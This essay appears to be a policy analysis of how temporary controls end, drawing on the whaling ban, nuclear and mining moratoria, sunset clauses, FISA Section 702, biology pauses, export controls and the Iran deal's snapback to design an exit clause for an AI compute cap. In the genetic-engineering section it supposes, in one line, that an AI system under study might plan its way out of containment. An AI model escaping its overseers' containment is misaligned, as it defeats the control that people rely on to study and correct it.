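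The original reason for the whaling ban, low stocks, still applies to some whales but not to others. Antarctic minke whales number in the hundreds of thousands, while Antarctic blue whales remain at a tiny fraction of their numbers before whaling. A ban based only on stocks would probably allow some hunting of minkes by now.

Governments were entitled to change their minds about whaling, but the problem is that they changed the purpose of a temporary ban without having to win a new vote for a permanent one. Starting the ban required a three-quarters majority, but just over a quarter of the votes could then keep it in place for a reason that might never have won such a majority. Countries that remember this have less reason to accept the next temporary limit.

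A compute cap could also easily outlast its original reason, because its supporters would want it for different reasons. Sanders's data-centre bill already combines AI safety with jobs, electricity prices, the climate and local consent. If researchers solved alignment, people who supported a cap to protect jobs would still want to keep it. They might be right, but they should then have to argue for a law about jobs. If they can keep the cap by refusing to certify that alignment is ready, the result of the readiness test will depend on their concerns about jobs rather than on alignment.

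Governments sometimes openly change the reason for a temporary control. In May 2022, Hungary's government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine days before its pandemic emergency ended, and so kept its power to rule by decree.

### Conditions that nobody could meet

Neither the whaling ban nor the Iran emergency had a precise exit criterion. Two American state laws did.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until there is a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste and the responsible federal agency has approved it. The state's Energy Commission must certify that these conditions are met, and the legislature can overturn a favourable finding. The commission found in 1978 that no such technology existed and reached the same conclusion in 2005. The ban was still in force in 2025.

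California cannot meet this condition by itself. A 1982 federal law committed the national government to start taking waste from power plants by the end of January 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. A company that wanted to build a plant in California therefore had to wait for federal officials and Nevada's politicians, who had little to gain from helping it. A successful repository in another country would not be enough, because an American agency has to approve the technology.

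Some supporters of the California law may have had reasons other than its stated purpose. Only the federal government can regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California presented it as an economic measure, meant to avoid plants with unpredictable disposal costs. The judges declined to look for other motives. Clearer disposal costs would give someone who opposed nuclear power on safety grounds no reason to support lifting the ban. The ban has not stopped California from running its existing plant at Diablo Canyon, which the legislature voted in 2022 to keep open for longer.

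Wisconsin's 1998 "prove it first" law applied to mines in sulfide ore, which can leak acid and heavy metals into water. The certifier, the state's Department of Natural Resources, could issue a permit only after the mining company identified a sulfide mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and one that had stayed clean for at least ten years after closing. A company planning a mine near Crandon offered examples but never got a permit, and two Native American tribes bought the site in 2003. No sulfide mine opened under the law. In December 2017 the governor signed a repeal that took effect in July 2018.

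The Wisconsin test was easy to understand and required real results instead of promises. But a cleaner method introduced in 1998 could not have passed before 2018, because demonstrating it would have taken ten years of mining and another ten after closure. The evidence also had to come from outside Wisconsin, since companies could not mine sulfide ore in the state to show that they could do it cleanly. A cap on AI training that covers every country and allows no exceptions for research leaves developers nowhere to produce the equivalent evidence.

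Supporters who choose a very strict test to prevent a limit from being lifted too early could also cause that to happen. Wisconsin's limit ended because a new majority wanted mining, even though no mine had passed the test. A compute cap with an impossible condition may last for decades, but it may also end suddenly, for political reasons, with the defences no better than when it began.

California's condition at least refers to a danger that still exists, because the United States has no permanent repository for nuclear waste. By its own terms, the ban is not overdue for lifting. Whether the ban is sensible depends on how much the missing repository matters, but the commission cannot consider that because it may only decide whether the technology exists.

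### What happens when laws expire

A sunset clause is meant to solve several of these problems by ending the control unless the legislature renews it. Evidence on how often legislatures simply renew such laws is patchy.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within a few years. By 1990 roughly a third of them had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much work. Texas, which kept its system, reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years. Since 1977 it has abolished about 40 outright and merged or moved about 50 more, a small share of probably about 500 reviews. Texas staff examine each agency for months before the vote, which is more scrutiny than most expiring laws receive.

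Laws passed in a crisis have a worse record. The Patriot Act put an expiry date on 16 of its surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. Parliament renewed or replaced it for 26 years, then wrote many of the powers into a permanent law. In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), the legal scholar John Finn was sceptical that expiry dates in anti-terrorism laws had produced the careful second look their supporters promised. France ended its two-year state of emergency over terrorism in November 2017, just after putting several of the emergency powers into an ordinary law with its own expiry date, and made those powers permanent in 2021.

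A temporary law that works should continue, so renewal is not proof of failure, but someone should check that the law works before it is renewed. When the House of Commons first had to decide whether to continue Britain's Coronavirus Act, in September 2020, it spent 90 minutes on powers that affected the whole country and voted 330 to 24 to continue them. Most of the temporary powers did expire on schedule in 2022.

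Comparative research on the pandemic gives stronger reassurance that leaders were restrained than that their emergency powers ended. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed responses to Covid-19 around the world and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained leaders in many countries. But they did the survey early in the pandemic, before anyone could see which powers would remain.

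### The surveillance law that lapsed

The best recent test of a sunset clause is Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Section 702 let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

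The next deadline was 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration*, 2026), but members of both parties wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for Americans. Congress passed short extensions while it argued. By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence (Michigan Public). Democrats who had supported the law refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice, and it expired on 12 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected this to be the first meaningful lapse in the law's history.

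Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired under its sunset clause when Congress did not renew it, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they run out, and lawmakers say a court approved a year of collection in March. Agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Two senior senators also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

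In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to bring back the warrantless surveillance law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law, wanted to finish before the new Congress met in January because he expected its members to insist on a very different version. More than 25 civil society groups objected that adding the renewal so late would avoid a proper debate. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the law (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

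The deadlines gave reformers some leverage. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it made the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data legally binding. The FBI's searches had already fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, so the law can't explain the whole drop.

Yet the law lapsed because of a quarrel over an appointment, not because anyone had found that the surveillance was unnecessary or that its harm to privacy outweighed its value. A compute cap with the same kind of clause could end because of a dispute over trade or Taiwan. The consequences would arrive sooner, because developers could start larger training runs the next day. A transition period like the one for Section 702 would give governments time to fix an accidental lapse, but it would also give them an excuse to miss the deadline.

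### The controls that people forget

These cases are a biased sample. People remember the Iran emergency because it has lasted 47 years, and few write about temporary rules that ended on time. Famous examples would make persistence look normal even if nine out of ten temporary controls ended promptly.

The Brennan Center list is useful here because it includes the emergencies that ended. One of the 33 has an unclear status. Of the other 32:

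- 13 ended within five years
- 10 ended after between five and 25 years
- 9 were still in force in June 2026

At least five of the 23 emergencies that ended did so only because a president replaced them with newer ones. But others ended when the situation changed, including those over Panama, Haiti and apartheid South Africa. Most emergencies on the list were therefore temporary. The 19 that lasted more than five years were much harder to end, since nine of them are still in force. Old emergencies may become habits, or emergencies may simply last as long as the crises behind them.

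Persistence also doesn't prove that the reason for a control has gone. In its notice continuing the 1995 emergency, the White House (2026) called Iran's actions "an unusual and extraordinary threat", and American forces were conducting military operations there that same month. The hostages came home long ago, but Iran in 2026 is a poor example of a case where nothing justified American sanctions. The emergency over export controls is better evidence of inertia, because it was meant to cover for a missing law that Congress had since passed.

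We cannot infer from national emergencies how likely a compute cap would be to last too long. Those emergencies are mostly sanctions that one person can renew, whereas a cap would affect some of the richest companies in the world and might need several governments to maintain it.

### Would an AI pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) argued in the 2023 debate on pausing AI that people who start a pause may not be able to control how long it lasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he cited moratoria that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering, and regulators so strict that they nearly stopped the activity they regulated. In his view, an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing years of unused computing power at once, or require ever harsher enforcement. He saw this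 as a strong argument against most kinds of pause, though he was open to a licensing system.

Nora Belrose expected the decision to lift a pause to become a culture war with almost no connection to the state of safety research. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* reports Bostrom's related worry that if fear of AI keeps growing, developing it at all could become taboo or illegal. People would then lose its benefits, including its help against other threats to humanity's survival. Scott Alexander, who wrote the debate summary, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought a century without AI had more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe or severe decline. Those are personal guesses, but anyone who shares them has more reason to fear a permanent pause than a short one.

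PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the largest general models, argues that governments can keep temporary limits from becoming permanent by stating in advance when development should resume. It suggests resuming once developers can build provably safe AI. It also wants broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop the most advanced systems safely.

Barnett is right that calling a control temporary does not make it so, but nuclear testing is a poor example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 under an informal moratorium, which collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground was a separate agreement, and governments chose to give it unlimited duration from the start.

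Limits on compute are also less likely than limits on whaling to become literally permanent, because a fixed cap becomes less effective over time. Alexander tried extreme compute limits in a forecasting tool and could delay its predicted date for transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. Keeping a cap effective for longer would require the harsher enforcement Barnett warned about, but governments would also have to defend the policy again each time they tightened it.

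David Manheim, another participant, doubted that a pause would remain in place indefinitely once everyone agreed that it was irrelevant. The export-control emergency suggests otherwise, at least for rules that impose little burden. People often leave such rules alone because no one is responsible for ending them. His optimism is more reasonable for a burdensome cap, but the hard part is getting everyone to agree. In the whaling dispute, for example, the two sides could not agree on what the ban was for.

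These cases weaken PauseAI's reply. California and Wisconsin both stated their conditions in advance, and no new plant or mine has met them. The members of the whaling commission set a date for their review and later accepted a scientific procedure, but kept the ban. Stated conditions make it easier to show that a government has changed a control's purpose, as the whaling scientists could, but they do not force the government to lift the control.

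PauseAI's main condition looks a lot like California's. Finke found that many developers regard provably safe AI as unattainable, so a pause that waits for it might never end as planned. PauseAI also says it would restrict only the largest general models, yet one of its triggers covers any general model likely to exceed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models that run on a good laptop now outperform GPT-4 on many tests.

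Its plan does avoid one of Wisconsin's mistakes by letting regulators approve particular training runs, so researchers could gather evidence about larger systems while the pause continued. If those runs went well, supporters of lifting the pause could point to the results, but they would still need a rule requiring someone to act on them.

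## Controls that did end, and how to design an ending

Many temporary controls on research and technology have ended, some because of new evidence and others because of commercial pressure or a change of government. For a compute cap, the important question is whether anyone has lifted such a control because a defence was ready.

### Genetic engineering

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape and infect people. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading, so an adequate defence alone could justify ending it.

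The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment and three grades of bacterium. A strain could reach the middle grade only if no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA in natural conditions. A team at the University of Alabama bred such a strain, and NIH certified it later that year.

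So this defence had a pass mark, a test and a certifier. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in 100 million takes 300 million trials without a failure. That was feasible because a single millilitre of culture can hold a billion bacteria.

NIH then loosened the guidelines in steps, with major revisions in 1979, 1980 and 1982, mainly because the danger looked smaller than scientists had feared. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not cause an epidemic even with added genes. In a laboratory with the highest level of containment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Commercial pressure was growing too. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that bacteria could make human insulin.

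Most of the people who judged the hazard also wanted to do the research. Their judgement has held up, but they could study the danger safely in a sealed room. AI researchers may not be able to do the same, because a system they create might plan its way out.

### Two pauses on virus research

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause was to last until the government completed a review and adopted a new policy. It stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exceptions.

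The review took three years. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017, on the day it published a procedure for assessing risky proposals. It did not claim that vaccines or laboratory safety had reached a particular standard. Officials then sent only a handful of projects through the procedure, which suggests the existence of the procedure was weak evidence of protection.

President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy. The office missed the deadline in early September, which prolonged the pause because the research was to stay suspended until the new policy was finished. A deadline for writing a policy does little to end a control that stays in force when officials miss the deadline.

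### Computers, codes and chips

From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of advanced technology to communist countries. Any member could block a sale. The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994 because the Soviet Union had collapsed and they wanted to trade with its successors. They kept their national controls and two years later replaced CoCom with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

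The United States also limited exports of fast computers, with speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. For civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, the speed above which a sale needed a licence rose from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, or about 73% a year. Ordinary computers kept reaching the limit. In 1999 the controls applied to Apple's new desktop computer, which the company advertised by showing it surrounded by tanks. Congress's auditors complained in 1998 that officials had raised the limits without properly assessing what rival militaries could do with faster machines.

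Rising thresholds can therefore look like a planned relaxation when officials are only abandoning limits they cannot enforce. Belfield notes that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order was also meant to rise over time, so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. Neither kind of increase depended on better defences.

Controls on encryption followed a similar course. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only products with short keys, which intelligence agencies could break. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of almost any strength to most countries after a single technical review. By then, foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, online shops needed it, and more than half the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free its export. A federal appeals court had also ruled that source code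 was protected speech. When the government announced the change, it proposed $80 million for an FBI centre to help the police deal with encrypted evidence, but it lifted the controls without waiting to see whether the centre would become a defence.

The US AI chip rules began in October 2022 with limits on sales to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and the government tightened the rules a year later. The diffusion rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. Close allies faced no limit, most countries had a quota of 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met strict security requirements, and rivals could import practically none (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would hold back American innovation and damage relations with other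 countries.

American policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. The government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July. In August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. Officials argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The formal loosening of January 2026 and the tightening that November were also about trade and rivalry.

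| Control | What mainly loosened or ended it | Had anyone judged a defence ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Scientists' agreement on containment | Partly; certification of a weakened strain came later |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1979 | Evidence of a smaller danger, helped by commercial pressure | No |
| Virus research pause, 2014–17 | A finished review procedure | No |
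| CoCom, 1994 | Collapse of the rival | No |
| Fast computers, 1996–2002 | Ordinary machines catching up | No |
| Encryption, 2000 | Commercial pressure, foreign products and lawsuits | No |
| AI chip rules, 2025–26 | Change of government and commercial pressure | No |

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which a defence played a large part, and there it was a condition for particular experiments. None of the seven controls ended because of a deadline. The sample is small and was chosen for its similarity to AI, but it suggests that a government that wants defences to determine when limits end will have to write that into the law.

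### The Iran deal as a design

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran has the most carefully designed ending of any recent agreement. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed to lift sanctions. The text, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), gives different limits different lengths:

| Length | Commitment |
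|---|---|
| About 8 years | Tightest limits on research into advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| 10 years | No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of an old type |
| 15 years | Enrichment to no more than 3.67%, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg |
| 20 years | Surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

The monitoring was to last longest, so inspectors would still have been watching after Iran became free to expand its nuclear program. A compute treaty could do the same by keeping its chip register for some years after the cap ended.

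Sanctions were to end in three stages, which EEAS's *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan as published by the EU's diplomatic service, sets out:

1. **Implementation Day** came when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had taken a list of steps, such as putting surplus centrifuges into storage. Earlier UN sanctions resolutions then ended.
2. **Transition Day** would come eight years after the deal took effect, or when the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever was earlier. The EU would end its remaining nuclear-related sanctions, and the American government would ask Congress to do the same.
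3. **Termination Day** would come after ten years. The resolution itself would end, unless the old sanctions had returned.

In Iraq, inspectors could report on disarmament, but the Security Council had to agree that it had happened. For Iran, the Council decided in advance that the sanctions resolutions would end when it received the IAEA's first report, so no permanent member could use its veto to keep them in force. The resolutions ended in January 2016.

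The words "whichever was earlier" gave Iran a reason to satisfy the inspectors quickly and a guarantee that the second stage would arrive even if they never reached a conclusion. That stage could therefore arrive without any evidence that Iran's programme was peaceful. "Whichever is later" would have required that evidence, but sanctions could have lasted for ever.

#### How the snapback worked

The powers that negotiated the deal worried that if Iran broke it, one of them would veto new sanctions. Just Security explains that the snapback gave them a way round the veto until October 2025. A country with a complaint would first take it through a dispute procedure, which could last about 35 days. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If the resolution failed, even because of a single veto, the old sanctions returned, so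 no permanent member could use its veto to block them. The process would take about 65 days from complaint to sanctions unless the parties extended it.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, but most Council members held that a country that had left the deal could not use it.

Transition Day arrived in October 2023 without a finding from the IAEA. The EU kept its sanctions, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Britain also kept its restrictions, citing Iran's "serious and escalating non-compliance" in the FCDO's *UK Statement on Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023). These sanctions could not end on that date unless governments acted to lift them.

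France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Termination Day. On 19 September only four of the 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and nine voted against (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A second attempt failed a week later (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, 2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

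#### The dispute

Iran, Russia and China said the notification was invalid because the three European governments had not completed the dispute procedure. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) points out that the Europeans had earlier used the same argument against Iran. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a country that believed there was significant non-performance. The resolution's wording supports Britain, but the deal attached to it describes the notification as the last stage of the procedure. The drafters could have prevented this disagreement with one sentence saying which text prevailed.

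In June 2026 the permanent members still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force, although UN staff said they were (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). The committee meant to oversee them had no chair and no experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel, whose members had never been approved. The snapback had restored the sanctions without being subject to a veto, but the panel meant to monitor them could still be vetoed.

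It also could not restore the 2015 situation. The IAEA says Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, but since Israel and the United States struck nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have been unable to check what happened to it (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)).

Under the resolution, the snapback also ended the timetable for closing the case and restored the old sanctions, which had no end date. When the United States and Iran agreed in June 2026 to negotiate, UN sanctions relief again depended on a deeply divided Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026). Any permanent member could now veto that relief.

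### A draft exit clause for a training cap

An exit clause for AI could take effect automatically after a report like the IAEA's and include long monitoring, while avoiding the gaps in the snapback. It could also loosen limits gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers this to a pause that ends all at once. The essay suggests setting a path in advance that applies unless someone overrides it, and giving larger allowances to companies with approved safety cases.

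The following draft is for an invented treaty whose members include the United States and China.

> **1. Steps.** The cap on training runs starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, rises to 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and then 10²⁷, and ends at the fourth step. Steps are at least 12 months apart. Inspections continue for five years after the cap ends. **2. Tests.** Each step requires separate passes for alignment, computer security and biodefence. The parties fix the pass marks for all four steps before the cap begins. Where a test needs an AI model, the certifier uses one trained under guard with 30 times the compute that the current cap allows. **3. Finding.** Any party may request a finding from a panel of 15 scientists, which considers only one request a year. Within six months, the panel answers "ready", "not ready" or "cannot tell" for each danger, and publishes its reasons and dissents. A late answer counts as "cannot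 tell". If all three answers are "ready", the cap rises 60 days later unless the United States and China both vote against it. Otherwise it stays. **4. Expiry.** The cap expires after three years, and every two years after that, unless a majority of the parties renew it in a recorded vote. An expired cap rises one step every six months, without tests, until it ends. **5. Snapback.** For two years after a step, any party may report a serious failure to the panel without first using any other procedure. The previous cap returns after 14 days unless the panel finds the report unfounded. The rest of this clause, including the expiry dates, stays in force. **6. Custody.** For two years after a step, developers keep all models trained above the previous cap in registered data centres and do not publish their weights. If the previous cap returns, they shut those models down.

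The factor of 30 in the second article covers a tenfold step and one year of threefold algorithmic progress. The cap ends slowly under the fourth article because a sudden end can cause a jump. felipecalerof warns that such a jump could take developers through the range of abilities where safety work is most useful faster than if nobody had paused.

#### If the defences are ready early

Suppose all three defences are good enough after 18 months and a government requests a finding at once. The panel answers at month 24, and the cap rises at month 26. If every later test also goes well, the remaining steps come at months 38, 50 and 62. Some limit would therefore remain for more than three and a half years after the defences were ready, though it would loosen each year.

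Imperfect tests would make the wait longer. If the tests are as unreliable as in the earlier example of combined tests, defences that are ready pass all three only about half the time, so each step takes about two attempts. The cap would then last nine years on average if the parties kept renewing it. If they let it expire at year three instead, it would end after five years at most.

The draft therefore leans towards keeping the cap too long, which is defensible for the first step, when there is little evidence. For later steps, the parties could allow a quicker repeat when only one test had failed, but more attempts would also give an unready defence more chances to pass by luck.

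#### If the defences are never ready

Suppose instead that alignment and computer security are ready but biodefence never is. With the same tests, the cap would rise by mistake in 6.4% of rounds. Over ten yearly rounds, the chance of at least one mistaken rise would be about 48%. If biodefence had to pass two independent tests in every round after its first failure, that chance would fall to about 12%, but a defence that had become ready would also fail the assessment more often.

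The renewal votes are a bigger threat to the cap. If each vote has an 80% chance of passing, there is only a 41% chance that all four pass, in years three, five, seven and nine. If a vote fails, governments have two years before the last step, and the defences may be no better by then.

Even if every vote succeeds, the cap weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after 6.3 years match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP using first-year algorithms. Developers would have gained the equivalent of three steps without passing a test. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, this takes three years. To prevent it, the parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly, which the draft allows only by treaty amendment. If a defence can never be ready, governments need a permanent policy with its own justification, and because the votes are recorded,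 they would at least have to debate one in public.

#### If a rival outside the agreement catches up

Suppose a country outside the treaty builds a cluster that can finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Even if the tests went well, the parties would need up to eight months to raise their own cap by one step. The draft has no provision for this, and a powerful member would most likely leave.

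A seventh article could allow an emergency response. If the panel found that an outsider would probably exceed the cap within a year, the parties could vote within 30 days to authorise one joint training run in a guarded facility. The permission would expire after a year and would not count as a step, so nobody could later cite it as evidence that the defences were ready. The cap would still apply to all other projects. But the United States and China would have to share a powerful model during a crisis, and either might prefer to build its own.

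Prevention may be easier. Belfield's plan to deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation would slow those that depend on imports, but not those that can make their own chips or have already bought what they need.

The panel would also have to check claims about rivals carefully. In 1960 many American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States was ahead. A government that wanted to escape the cap would have a strong reason to exaggerate in the same way.

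### What a snapback cannot recall

A restored cap stops new training runs but does not remove models already trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, while the draft's snapback takes 14 days. Keeping the model in registered data centres reduces the risk but delays open publication by two years, and it does not protect against a thief or a developer who breaks the rules. After two years the developer may publish the weights, and a failure discovered in the third year would then come too late to contain them.

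Chips are slower to move but also hard to recover. The American government could tighten its export rules in November 2026, but a new licence requirement would not bring back chips that customers already have. Each step in loosening a cap would encourage companies to buy more hardware, so inspectors would have more chips to watch if the cap were restored. Buterin proposes chips that need regular signatures to keep running, which would make a recall possible, but only for hardware sold with that feature.

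A training cap also does not limit some sources of progress. Caputo describes how companies have improved their models by letting them "reason" for longer when they answer, which may need no larger training run. An essay by felipecalerof cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that final training runs use about 10% of research and development compute. Much of the rest goes to experiments that produce better algorithms. The essay therefore recommends a limit on all research compute, with a training cap as a backstop. This broader limit would be harder to enforce, because a company could describe an experiment as ordinary customer use. It would also slow safety research unless the parties exempted that research.

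The draft removes the dispute procedure that caused the argument over Iran, but it cannot make a powerful country accept the result. If the United States triggered the snapback and China called the report false, inspectors would still need China's permission to enter Chinese data centres. They would likewise need American permission if the roles were reversed. The parties could reduce this risk by appointing the panel and the inspectors before the cap began, paying them several years in advance, and naming replacements who would take over automatically. Russia and China were able to keep monitors off the Iran sanctions because the monitors' appointments still needed approval after the sanctions had returned.
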